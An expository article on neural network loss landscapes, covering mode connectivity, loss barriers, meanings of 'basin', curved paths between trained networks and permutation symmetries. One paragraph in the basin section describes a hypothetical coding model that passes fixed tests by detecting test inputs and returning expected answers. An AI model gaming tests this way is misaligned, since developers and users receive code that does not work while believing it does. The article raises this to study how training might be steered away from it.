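# Mode connectivity, permutation symmetry and the shape of neural network solution sets

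## Solutions, barriers and three meanings of "basin"

When two neural networks of the same design learn the same task in separate training runs, they end with very different internal numbers. Yet a continuous path of intermediate settings often joins the two, and every setting on that path fits the training data about as well as the networks at its ends. This property, called mode connectivity, was unexpected. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the older picture, in which each trained network sat at the bottom of its own valley with high walls on every side. The evidence for that picture was that the fit usually does collapse halfway along the straight line between two trained networks. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis on combining trained networks, traces how the picture changed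 from isolated low points to low curves between pairs of those points, and then to a broad connected region that may hold most of the networks training finds.

### Weights, loss and the set of solutions

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, called neurons or hidden units. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function. A list of all the network's weights gives the coordinates of a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. VGG-16, one of the image classifiers trained in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), has a weight space with 14.7 million dimensions.

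The training loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data at a given point in weight space. The squared loss, for example, averages the squared difference between the network's output and the target. If the loss is pictured as a height above each point, weight space becomes a landscape and training a search for low ground. The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights. At each step, it takes a small random batch of training examples, finds the direction in which the loss on that batch rises most steeply, and moves the weights slightly the opposite way. It repeats this many thousands of times. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are both random, two runs take different routes and stop in different places.

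A solution is any setting of the weights whose training loss is close to the lowest attainable value, and the solution set is the collection of all solutions for one architecture and one training objective. This set is usually continuous because there are usually more weights than conditions on them. Each training example requires the network's output on one input to equal a target, which normally removes one dimension from weight space, just as one equation in three unknowns leaves a two-dimensional surface. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves a version of this for networks with one output, a smooth activation function, and more weights (n) than training examples (d). The points of zero squared loss form a smooth surface of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. Where the gradients of the d conditions are linearly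 independent, the loss curves upward in d independent directions and has no curvature in the remaining n − d. The theorem allows the surface to be empty, but Cooper also shows that it exists for feedforward networks with a suitable smooth activation and at least as many neurons in the last hidden layer as there are training examples. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) extends the result to several outputs, where each example removes as many dimensions as the network has outputs.

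For VGG-16 on the CIFAR-10 dataset, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, the count gives 500,000 conditions and leaves about 14.2 million dimensions of solutions. This figure is only a guide, because networks of this kind use an activation function with a kink (ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged) and train on a classification loss that approaches zero without reaching it. The argument may not apply to smaller networks at all. ResNet-20, which Frankle and colleagues trained on the same images, has about 274,000 weights, fewer than the number of conditions.

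The smallest network that shows the effect has two weights. It multiplies its input x by a to get the value of its one hidden unit, then multiplies that value by b, with no nonlinear step, so f(x) = abx. Its task is to return its input. One training example is enough, input 1 with target 1, and the squared loss is then L(a, b) = (ab − 1)². Two weights and one condition leave a one-dimensional solution set, the hyperbola ab = 1. Both weights are positive on one branch and negative on the other. Every point on either branch outputs x for every x, so all the solutions compute the same function. In larger networks, solutions need only agree on the training data, so they may compute different functions.

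### Paths and barriers

A path between two solutions θ and θ′ is a continuous route through weight space that starts at one and arrives at the other. Its loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss along the way exceeds the value that a straight-line average of the two end losses would give at that point. For the straight path the definition reads:

barrier(θ, θ′) = max over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of [ L((1 − t)θ + tθ′) − ((1 − t)L(θ) + tL(θ′)) ]

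Two solutions are mode connected if some path between them, straight or curved, has a barrier close to zero. They are linearly mode connected if the straight path does, a stronger property called linear mode connectivity (LMC).

Papers differ slightly in what they subtract. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula above. Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean of the two end losses at every t, as do Crisostomi and *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026). The choice makes no difference when the ends have equal loss. But if the loss rises linearly from 0 at one end to 0.1 at the other, the formula above gives a barrier of 0, while subtracting the mean gives one of 0.05.

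The threshold for "close to zero" is also a convention. Frankle and colleagues measured classification error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line and accepted a rise of less than two percentage points. Loss can also change while error stays the same, because multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a positive constant changes its loss but not its predicted classes. Ito and colleagues therefore rescale the scores before reporting a loss barrier. A barrier figure is hard to interpret without knowing which quantity was measured.

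On the straight line from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), the two-weight network has weights 1 + t and 1 − t/2, whose product is 1 + t(1 − t)/2. The product peaks at 1.125 halfway along, where the loss is 0.125², or about 0.016. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. Kiss and colleagues note that in real networks, too, the highest loss tends to fall near the midpoint. If the far end moves along the branch to (c, 1/c), the product at the midpoint becomes 1 + (c − 1)²/(4c), and the barrier grows without limit as c increases. It is about 4.1 for c = 10 and about 600 for c = 100. The hyperbola still connects the two ends with zero loss along the whole path.

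Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) prove that this is general in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*. Whatever its earlier layers, any network in which the activation function before the last layer scales when its input scales has pairs of solutions that lie in one connected piece of the solution set but have an arbitrarily high straight-line barrier between them. The construction needs very large weights, and for rescaled copies of a single solution they show that the barrier stays bounded if the weights do. They suggest that straight-line barriers are often low in practice because SGD reaches only a small part of the solution set, which seems plausible, but they do not prove it.

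The two branches of the hyperbola are a harder case. On any continuous path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), the weight a changes from 1 to −1, so it must equal zero at some point. There the network outputs zero and the loss is 1, so a barrier separates the two networks even though they compute the same function.

Increasing the network's width (the number of neurons per layer) from one hidden unit to two removes the barrier. The function is now f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and the old solutions correspond to networks whose second unit has zero weights: (1, 1) becomes a = b = (1, 0) and (−1, −1) becomes a = b = (−1, 0). The path a = b = (cos s, sin s), with s running from 0 to π, connects them. The sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ equals cos² s + sin² s = 1 for every s, so the loss stays at zero along the whole path. The first unit's weights pass through zero and change sign while the second unit compensates. At the halfway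 point, the second unit computes the whole function, and the network is the starting one with its neurons reordered, which never changes what a network computes.

Similar jumps occur in less artificial networks. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) treats shallow ReLU networks that learn to copy a target network with n neurons. If the learner also has n neurons, there are n! isolated solutions, one for each ordering. If it has more, there is a continuous family of infinitely many solutions. Zhao and colleagues find that the solution set of a two-layer linear network has two separate pieces at every width, but this is compatible with the first result because they assume hidden layers exactly as wide as the input. The sign of a determinant then separates the two pieces, as the sign of *a* does in the one-unit network, and there is no extra neuron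 to provide a path between them.

Spare neurons do not guarantee connectivity either. For any width, Kuditipudi and colleagues construct a dataset, labelled by a network with only two hidden units, on which the wide network has optimal solutions that no low-loss path connects. Claims of mode connectivity therefore apply to the solutions that training typically finds, and extending them to solutions that ordinary training rarely or never reaches needs separate evidence.

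### What people mean by a basin

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) remark in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* that the literature often uses "basin" loosely, for any area where the loss is low. The term has at least three meanings.

The strictest meaning is the linear basin, a group of solutions in which a straight line with almost no barrier joins every pair. Neyshabur and colleagues formally define a similar basin as a convex set, one that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, with nearly constant loss inside and higher loss just outside. They required convexity because other researchers had already found curved low-loss paths between apparently any two trained networks, so a definition that allowed curves would have put all the networks in one basin and been useless for their experiments. Crisostomi and *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode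 symmetries* (2023) also use "basin" in the straight-line sense.

A connected region is a group of solutions joined by low-loss paths of any shape. It can contain many linear basins.

The third meaning comes from the study of dynamical systems, where a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process reaches a given destination. For neural networks, the process is training. Frankle and colleagues write SGD as a function of the starting weights and a random draw that fixes the order of the examples and any random changes to them. Because the same starting weights can lead to different destinations on different draws, we can only describe where training is likely to end.

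The two-weight network has only one training example, so its training has no such randomness and its basins of attraction can be worked out exactly. A gradient step of size η subtracts 2η(ab − 1)b from a and 2η(ab − 1)a from b, so it multiplies a + b by 1 − 2η(ab − 1). For small steps this factor is positive, so a + b never changes sign. Training therefore ends on the positive branch if a + b starts above zero and on the negative branch if it starts below zero. For example, very small steps from (3, −1), where the loss is 16, take the weights to about (2.85, 0.35).

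Each branch is thus a connected region whose basin of attraction is half of the plane, so those two meanings agree here. In the linear sense, though, (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) are in different basins, because the straight line between them has a barrier of 600 even though they share a branch and a half-plane. Linear basins also lack clear edges. Each step from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), (4, 0.25), (8, 0.125) and (16, 0.0625) has a barrier of 0.016, which would fall below a lenient threshold, but the direct line from the first point to the last has a barrier of about 12.4. The definition therefore has to require a low barrier on the straight line between every pair of points, not just between neighbors in a chain.

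With two hidden units, the connected region and the basin of attraction also differ. All solutions now form one connected region, which includes the networks a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (−1, 0), although the straight line between them still passes through zero weights, where the loss is 1. The same calculation as before shows that small gradient steps change the length of the vector a + b but never its direction. If a + b points to the right when training starts, it therefore still points to the right at the solution training reaches. Training does not follow the circular path round to a = b = (−1, 0), even though the loss is zero all along it.

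Which meaning of "basin" is used matters for a practical problem in AI training. Suppose developers reward a coding model for passing a fixed set of tests. One solution is a model that writes programs that do what the user asked for. Another is a model whose programs check whether the input is one of the test inputs, return the expected answer if it is, and are useless on any other input. Both earn the same reward, but the first is the intended solution and the second is a loophole solution. Do the two kinds of solution lie in separate basins, in any of the three senses, or in one region where a model could move from one to the other without the loss rising? And would either answer give developers a way to steer training towards the intended solution?

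## Curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks

Two trained networks may be connected by a curved path of low loss even if the loss rises along the straight line between them, and a space with millions of dimensions contains a great many possible paths. *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (Freeman and Bruna, 2016) was an early study of such paths, with a theorem for networks with one hidden layer and a search algorithm for larger ones.

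Their main tool was the sublevel set, which contains all weight settings with loss at most α. This set is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path along which the loss never rises above α. If the set is connected for every α, the landscape has no strict local minimum except the lowest one, because a higher minimum would be cut off from the rest of the set when α equals its loss.

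Two low-loss networks cannot always be joined by a low-loss path. Freeman and Bruna describe a network with two hidden ReLU units that learns from data in two clusters. Swapping the units gives an equally good network, but it also swaps the rows of the 2 × 2 matrix of weights into them, which flips the sign of its determinant. Every path between the two networks therefore passes through a matrix with determinant zero, where the loss is at least 1/2, although the loss at the ends can be arbitrarily close to zero.

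For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a penalty on large weights, Freeman and Bruna prove that any two networks with loss at most λ are connected by a path on which the loss never exceeds the larger of λ and a quantity ε, which shrinks as the layer gets wider. Roughly, this is because a wide layer is likely to contain pairs of units that respond to almost the same combination of inputs, so one unit in a pair can replace the other with little increase in loss.

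The search algorithm starts from two networks trained to the same target loss and checks the straight line between them. If the loss on the line exceeds the target, the algorithm takes the network at the midpoint (or at the worst point), trains it down to the target and inserts it between the other two. It then repeats the process on the two new segments, and stops when the loss along every segment stays below the target. Freeman and Bruna tested this on small networks fitting polynomials, on image classifiers and on a network that predicts the next word of a text. It connected the networks in every case except a counterexample they had constructed to make it fail. However, the chains became longer and needed more segments as the target loss fell, and the CIFAR-10 image classifiers needed long detours even at a modest 80% test accuracy. Whether networks trained to a competitive standard were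 connected remained open.

### Training the bend of a curve

Early in 2018, two groups independently reported that curved low-loss paths connect separately trained networks. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used a method that amounts to training a curve instead of a network.

Take two networks θ and θ′ from separate runs and hold both fixed. Then choose a family of curves between them with one adjustable point β, which is itself a full set of network weights. The simplest family is a chain of two straight segments, from θ to β and from β to θ′. A smoother choice is the quadratic Bezier curve, an arc that bends towards β without passing through it:

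φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ + 2t(1 − t)β + t²θ′, for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1

Training adjusts β to minimize the average of the loss L(φ(t)) over t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each step picks a random t, computes the weights φ(t), and finds the gradient of the loss at those weights on a batch of training examples. The gradient for β is this gradient multiplied by β's coefficient in φ(t), which is 2t(1 − t) for the Bezier curve. Steps with t near 1/2 therefore move β most, and steps with t near 0 or 1 hardly move it. One pass through the training data usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

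One bend greatly lowers the barrier in the two-weight network f(x) = abx. The straight line from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) has a barrier of about 4.1, while a chain that bends at (3.16, 0.316), on the hyperbola of solutions, has a barrier of about 0.14. The method would do slightly better by moving the bend a little inside the hyperbola, which lowers the two humps and adds a much smaller loss at the bend.

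Garipov and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have the same number of training images but 10 and 100 classes. Most of these experiments used ResNets, which have skip connections that add a layer's input to its output. The table gives the highest training loss and test error among 121 evenly spaced points on each path. The loss includes a penalty on large weights.

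| Network and data | Ends | Straight line | Bezier curve | Chain with one bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 / 7.0% | 2.57 / 90% | 0.04 / 7.0% | 0.045 / 7.3% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 / 5.7% | 2.61 / 80% | 0.022 / 6.2% | 0.047 / 7.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 / 4.6% | 2.20 / 67% | 0.038 / 4.8% | 0.037 / 10.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.14 / 29.9% | 4.94 / 99% | 0.14 / 31.2% | 0.20 / 30.9% |
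| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 / 24.4% | 5.53 / 99% | 0.10 / 26.1% | 0.11 / 26.1% |

Random guessing gives an error of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100, so the straight line between two VGG-16 networks passes through a network that does no better than guessing. On the Bezier curves, the test error never rises more than 1.7 percentage points above that of the worse end. On the Wide ResNet chain, by contrast, the test error more than doubles at some point while the training loss stays flat, so a path that is flat in training loss can still pass through networks that do worse on new data. The Bezier curve also did better than the straight line for a recurrent network that predicts the next word of a text. Its test perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between) was about 79 at the ends, 616 at its worst on the straight line and 84 at its worst on the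 Bezier curve.

The low training loss along these curves distinguishes them from an artifact that Garipov and colleagues describe, in which rescaling a network's weights leaves its predicted classes unchanged. Suppose that in a ReLU network without batch normalization (a step that standardizes each neuron's values over a batch of examples), all connection weights are multiplied by a number t between 0 and 1, and the constant terms in layer i by t to the power i. All output scores then shrink by the same factor, so the predicted classes stay the same. A path that shrinks one network almost to nothing and then grows the other therefore keeps the classification error low everywhere except at the point where all the weights are zero. But with ten classes, the training loss rises to about ln 10, or 2.3, because a network with weights near zero gives the classes almost equal probabilities.

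Along the trained curves, the loss stays low but the predictions change. To measure the change, Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a curve with those of a network further along it. This would not reduce the error if the two networks made identical predictions. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the error of the averaged predictions began to fall about a tenth of the way along the curve, and from four tenths of the way it was as low as when they averaged the two ends. The curves are not unique. Two chains trained with different random seeds between the same pair of VGG-16 networks had bends 29.6 apart in weight space, while the ends were 50 apart.

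Garipov and colleagues used this finding to build an ensemble without training several networks from scratch. They trained one network most of the way, then repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate to move it through low-loss regions, saving a copy each time the rate was lowest. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, averaging the copies' predictions gave an error of 25.7%, against 27.4% for a single network trained in the usual way for the same total time.

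### Elastic bands

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used the nudged elastic band, a method from physics and chemistry for finding the easiest route for a molecule to change from one stable arrangement to another. The band is a string of intermediate weight settings, called pivots, between two fixed ends. Each pivot moves only along the part of the downhill direction that is perpendicular to the band. If the pivots were instead joined by springs and free to move straight downhill, weak springs would let them slide off the highest part of the path, which is the part that needs measuring, and stiff springs would pull the band tight across corners. In the version that Draxler and colleagues used, a separate step keeps the pivots evenly spaced.

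The loss can be high between two pivots that both have low loss, so checking only the pivots is not enough. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) had already reported this problem with an elastic band in a network of only 136 weights, where the valleys curved so sharply that points interpolated between neighboring pivots had a much larger loss. Draxler and colleagues therefore also measured the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbors and added a pivot wherever the loss there rose too far above the straight-line estimate. A run took 14 rounds and about as much computation as training the network once.

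Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts for each architecture. In the ResNets and in DenseNets, another design with many skip connections, any two networks shared at most 70% of their mistakes on test images, so the networks were substantially different. The method did not have to link every pair directly, because paths can be joined. If a path from A to B peaks at a loss of 0.02 and one from B to C peaks at 0.03, together they form a path from A to C that peaks at 0.03. A tree of paths connecting all the networks therefore gives an upper bound on the lowest peak loss achievable between every pair. To lower these bounds, Draxler and colleagues kept replacing the path in the tree with the highest peak.

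For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.016 at the ends of the paths and 0.032 at their highest point, and the test error rose from 8.5% to at most 8.9%. Draxler and colleagues' phrase "essentially no barriers" fits these figures, because an untrained network has a loss of 2.3. It fits ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 less well, because the training loss there rose nearly sevenfold, from 0.043 to 0.298, and the test error rose from 30.3% to 32.4%. The networks had already fallen below a loss of 0.298 about halfway through training. This barrier of 0.26 is small compared with the untrained loss of 4.6 but large compared with the loss of a finished network. Draxler and colleagues point out that the figures are only upper bounds and expect a better-tuned search to find lower paths.

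They also report that barriers shrink as networks become wider and deeper. In their networks with one convolutional layer, going from 12 to 96 channels cut the barrier on CIFAR-10 from 0.095 to 0.058, but on CIFAR-100 it reduced the barrier only from 0.286 to 0.276. Adding a second layer to a network with 48 channels cut the barrier from 0.30 to 0.18. Garipov and colleagues widened the fully connected layers of a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers. As they did so, the gap between the worst loss on the curve and the loss at its ends narrowed, and the curve became shorter relative to the straight line between its ends.

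A tree of paths joins many networks, but each path is one-dimensional. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021) extends connecting curves to connecting volumes built from simplexes. A simplex is a line segment in one dimension, a triangle in two and a tetrahedron in three. In a low-loss simplex, every weighted average of the corner networks is a solution, which is a much stronger property than low loss along the edges.

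### Why the paths exist

Draxler and colleagues guessed that low-loss paths exist because networks have spare capacity. They gave the example of a network with two hidden neurons that computes the exclusive-or of two inputs. The neurons cannot gradually swap roles without causing errors, but they can if a third neuron temporarily takes over one of the roles. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed this idea into a theorem about networks of any depth.

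Their condition is dropout stability, named after dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons. A solution is ε-dropout stable if one can switch off some set of at least half the neurons in each hidden layer, scale up the rest to compensate, and raise the loss by no more than ε. This must also hold when one halves only the layers from any given level upwards and leaves the lower layers whole. The theorem guarantees a path between any two such solutions on which the loss never exceeds that of the worse solution by more than ε.

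The proof uses two facts. First, if the loss is convex in the network's output, as the usual losses are, it is also convex in the weights of the last layer. So if those weights move along a straight line while all the others stay fixed, the loss never exceeds the higher of its values at the two ends. Second, if a neuron's output weights are all zero, changing its input weights doesn't affect the network's output. Suppose that A and B each have one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and that 50 of them are enough for a low loss. The path from A to B then runs as follows.

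1. Move A's output weights in a straight line until they are zero for the 50 dispensable neurons and scaled up for the other 50. By convexity and dropout stability, the loss rises by at most ε.
2. The 50 dispensable neurons are now idle. Give them the input weights of the 50 neurons that B needs. Nothing changes in the output.
3. The hidden layer now holds half of A and half of B side by side. Move the output weights in a straight line from A's half to B's half. By convexity, the loss stays below that of the worse half.
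4. A's neurons are now idle, but B's may be in the wrong places. To move a neuron from position 7 to an idle position 30, copy its input weights to position 30 and then shift its output weights across. Both neurons produce the same value, so the output stays the same throughout.
5. Give the idle neurons the input weights that B's dispensable neurons had, and run the first step backwards for B.

In deeper networks, the construction starts at the last hidden layer and works down, building two half-width networks side by side and switching between them at the output. The number of straight segments grows in proportion to the depth. Ten segments are enough at any depth under a stronger condition, noise stability, which roughly requires that small random disturbances to one layer's values have little effect on later layers. If a much narrower network can also do the task, a smaller share of the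 neurons has to be dispensable.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether trained networks meet these conditions. They first trained small image classifiers, with three layers of 32 filters (the neurons of a convolutional network), on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each network, they tried 20 random subsets of filters and kept the best. The networks were fairly dropout stable even though they had been trained without dropout. On CIFAR-10, they built a path of the kind the proof describes between two VGG-11 networks trained with dropout. Loss stayed fairly low and accuracy fairly high along it, whereas the straight line reached a loss of 2.34 and an accuracy of 10%. Removing filters did more harm in the first three layers, where the VGG-11 networks had been trained with a lower dropout rate. The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from small networks and, for CIFAR-10, from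 training that favors dropout stability, which the proof requires.

The dropout stability condition also explains why connectivity can fail at any width. Kuditipudi and colleagues constructed a dataset as a counterexample. One optimal solution uses two hidden neurons, one of them with a negative output weight, and another uses all h neurons with positive output weights. Any path between them passes through a network with one output weight at zero and the other h − 1 positive, and no such network is optimal. If h is at least 4, the two-neuron solution is dropout stable. The other cannot be, because the theorem would then connect the two without any rise in loss. The paths in the theorem therefore depend on spare neurons in both solutions, which a wide architecture does not guarantee. According to Zhao and colleagues, Shevchenko and Mondelli later found that SGD solutions become more dropout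 stable as networks widen, so width does help trained networks meet the condition.

### How much width the theorems need

The fourth step of the path, copying a neuron and shifting its output weights, also explains the shape of the solution set. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek et al., 2021) starts from the smallest width r* at which a network with one hidden layer reaches zero loss, and adds h neurons. The zero-loss set is then a connected union of affine subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents), each of dimension at least h.

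The smallest case has r* = 1 and h = 1. Suppose the activation function has no special symmetries, so that a single neuron can do the task with only one choice of weights. In the network with two neurons, the first can do the task alone while the second has a zero output weight and arbitrary input weights. These solutions form one subspace, and swapping the neurons' roles gives another. The third subspace is a line, on which both neurons have the correct input weights and their output weights add up to the correct total. The line touches each of the other two subspaces at one point and so joins them. Zhao and colleagues summarize the general result by saying that adding one neuron to each layer of a minimal-width network connects all the solutions that differ only in the order of their neurons.

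One extra neuron per layer is a very small requirement. However, the theorem applies when the minimal network fits the data exactly, and it covers only solutions at exactly zero loss. Connected solutions are also not necessarily easy to reach. With few extra neurons, subspaces of critical points inherited from smaller networks, where the gradient is zero but the loss need not be, outnumber the zero-loss subspaces. The zero-loss subspaces outnumber them only when h is much larger than r*.

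Quynh Nguyen's *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) shows that every sublevel set of the loss is connected and unbounded if the first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons, where N is the number of training examples, and the later layers do not get wider towards the output. The activation function must be piecewise linear and strictly increasing or decreasing. This excludes the plain ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs, but allows the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope there. Nguyen's *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021) lowers the requirement to N + 1 neurons and shows that N can be too few. The theorem does not depend on how training reached a solution or how that solution fits the data, so it also covers pairs of networks that rely on different features of the input.

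For CIFAR-10, N + 1 is 50,001. Each image has 3,072 input values, so the first layer alone would need about 154 million weights, more than ten times as many as the entire slimmed-down VGG-16 that Frankle and colleagues trained on these images. For ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the first layer would need more than 1.2 million neurons. Draxler and colleagues wrote that leading networks at the time had dozens or hundreds of neurons or channels per layer.

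The theorem of Freeman and Bruna requires even wider networks. Its ε shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/n), where m is the number of hidden units and n the number of input values. Halving ε takes 2ⁿ times as many units, which is a factor of about 10²³⁶ for MNIST images, with their 784 input values. These are worst-case guarantees, and paths appeared in the experiments at far smaller widths, so the theorems cannot explain why those networks are connected. The explanation based on dropout stability comes closer because it puts no condition on the number of training examples, but one has to check its premise for each pair of networks.

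Zhao and colleagues found that the solution set of a two-layer linear network has two separate pieces when the hidden layer is exactly as wide as the input. With l layers and all hidden layers as wide as the input, there are 2^(l−1) pieces, again whatever the width. Adding a skip connection can reduce this number, as it does from four to three in the smallest three-layer example, which has one neuron per layer.

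A curve found by optimization shows that a low-loss path exists, provided the loss does not jump between the sampled points. A failed search is weak evidence that no path exists, as Freeman and Bruna stress, because the algorithm may have missed one. The searches also started with two trained networks and used both to shape the curve, while ordinary training has only its current position and the local slope. Kuditipudi and colleagues add that connectivity does not imply that a local search can find the best solution efficiently. The claim that solutions form a single connected region also rests on samples of networks trained with standard recipes. Draxler and colleagues used ten networks per architecture, and Garipov and colleagues used pairs. According to Garipov and colleagues, Akhilesh Gotmare and co-workers later connected networks trained with different batch sizes, optimizers and forms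 of data augmentation, which widens the sample.

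## Reordering neurons and other changes that leave the function the same

Two networks with the same neurons in a different order compute the same function but are different points in weight space. The path that Kuditipudi and colleagues build between two networks therefore needs a step that only moves neurons from one position to another. Researchers call a change of weights that leaves the function the same a parameter symmetry. The best-known example is permutation symmetry, the freedom to reorder the neurons of a hidden layer.

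A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x). Row i of the matrix W₁ holds the input weights of hidden unit i, column i of W₂ holds its output weights, and σ applies the same activation function to each unit separately. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in every row and every column and zeros elsewhere, so PW₁ is W₁ with its rows in a new order. Replace W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ, where Pᵀ is the transpose of P. The new network computes

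W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

The first equality holds because σ applies the same function to every unit, so reordering the units before or after σ gives the same result. The second holds because Pᵀ undoes P. The same argument works for each hidden layer of a deeper network, where the next layer undoes the reordering.

Suppose W₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and W₂ = (1, −1), so that f(x) = σ(x₁) − σ(x₂). Swapping the two hidden units changes the rows of W₁ to (0, 1) and (1, 0) and changes W₂ to (−1, 1), but leaves f unchanged. But halfway between these two weight settings, every entry of W₁ is 1/2 and both output weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

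In the linear network with two hidden units, f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, the solutions a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (0, 1) both compute f(x) = x, but they use different units. On the straight line between them, a = b = (1 − t, t), and the sum of products is (1 − t)² + t². It falls to 1/2 at the midpoint, where the loss is 0.25. Swapping the units of one network makes the two points coincide, which removes the barrier. Separately trained networks are not exact reorderings of each other, and it is only a conjecture that reordering also removes the barriers between them.

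A layer of m units has m! orderings, which is about 3.5 × 10¹¹⁶⁶ for 512 units. A network with two such layers has the square of that number, about 1.2 × 10²³³³.

### Discrete and continuous symmetries

Reordering neurons leaves the function the same because reordering before applying σ gives the same result as reordering after. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) points out that any other operation with this property also gives a symmetry. For example, tanh is odd, so tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), and flipping the signs of all the input and output weights of a tanh unit changes nothing. The units of the linear network are odd too. Its solutions a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (−1, 0) have a barrier of 1 on the straight line between them. Swapping the units of the second network lowers the barrier only to 0.25, but flipping the signs of its first unit's weights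 makes the two networks identical.

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the symmetries of common network components. These are the main ones for a hidden layer of m units:

| Change | Where it works | Effect on the weights | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Units with the same activation function | Permutes the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ | Discrete, m! copies |
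| Sign flip | tanh and other odd functions | Negates a unit's input and output weights | Discrete, 2ᵐ copies |
| Rescaling | ReLU and similar functions | Multiplies a unit's input weights by c > 0 and divides its output weights by c | Continuous |
| Invertible map | Linear layers | Turns W₁ into gW₁ and W₂ into W₂g⁻¹ for any invertible matrix g | Continuous |

Batch normalization adds another continuous symmetry, because it cancels any positive rescaling of a unit's input weights. Attention layers in language models also have symmetries under invertible maps.

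A continuous symmetry joins its copies because it can be applied gradually. For example, a ReLU unit can be rescaled by a factor of 10 by raising c smoothly from 1 to 10. The network computes the same function at every value of c, so the loss is constant along the whole path. The hyperbola ab = 1 is a path of this kind. A swap of two units can't be applied gradually, because a matrix halfway between P and the identity mixes the units, and a nonlinear σ doesn't generally commute with mixing. The swapped copies may still be connected, but the symmetry itself doesn't provide the path.

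*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) builds on a 1992 result by Héctor Sussmann about networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. For almost every weight setting, the only other settings that compute the same function are those reached by reordering the hidden units or flipping their signs. These settings are isolated points, so the function must change along any path between them, although the training loss may stay low.

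The exceptions are networks with a redundant unit. Such a unit has zero input or output weights, or it has the same input weights and bias (constant term) as another unit, possibly with all signs reversed. Farrugia-Roberts proves that all the weight settings that compute the same function as such a network form a connected set. The redundant unit serves as an empty slot, and three rounds of the copy-and-shift move from Kuditipudi and colleagues' proof can swap two units. If the function needs at most half of the available units, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two of its weight settings.

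In ReLU networks, different parameter settings can give the same function even when reordering and rescaling neurons cannot turn one into the other. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(wx + c) outputs zero everywhere if w = 0 and c ≤ 0, so (w, c) = (0, 0) and (0, −1) give the same function, although no rescaling relates them. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, Grigsby and co-workers found that networks are more likely to be free of such hidden symmetries when their layers are wider, and less likely when they are deeper.

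### Why a permutation joins the solutions of a linear network

Linear networks have so much continuous symmetry that we can describe their solution sets completely. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao and colleagues find that the solution set of a two-layer linear network has two separate pieces when the inputs, targets and weights are all h × h matrices and the input matrix X and target matrix Y are invertible. Zero loss means W₂W₁X = Y, so W₁ must be invertible, and each invertible W₁ has exactly one W₂ that solves the equation. The solution set therefore has the same shape as the set of invertible h × h matrices, which has one piece with positive determinant and one with negative determinant.

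Two solutions are disconnected when their W₁ matrices have determinants of opposite sign. For example, let X and Y be the 2 × 2 identity matrix. One solution has the identity for both W₁ and W₂. Another has the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) for both, which flips the sign of the second coordinate twice and so leaves the input unchanged. On any path between them, the determinant of W₁ changes from 1 to −1, so it must be zero at some point. At that point, W₁ maps some nonzero input to zero, so the squared loss is at least 1.

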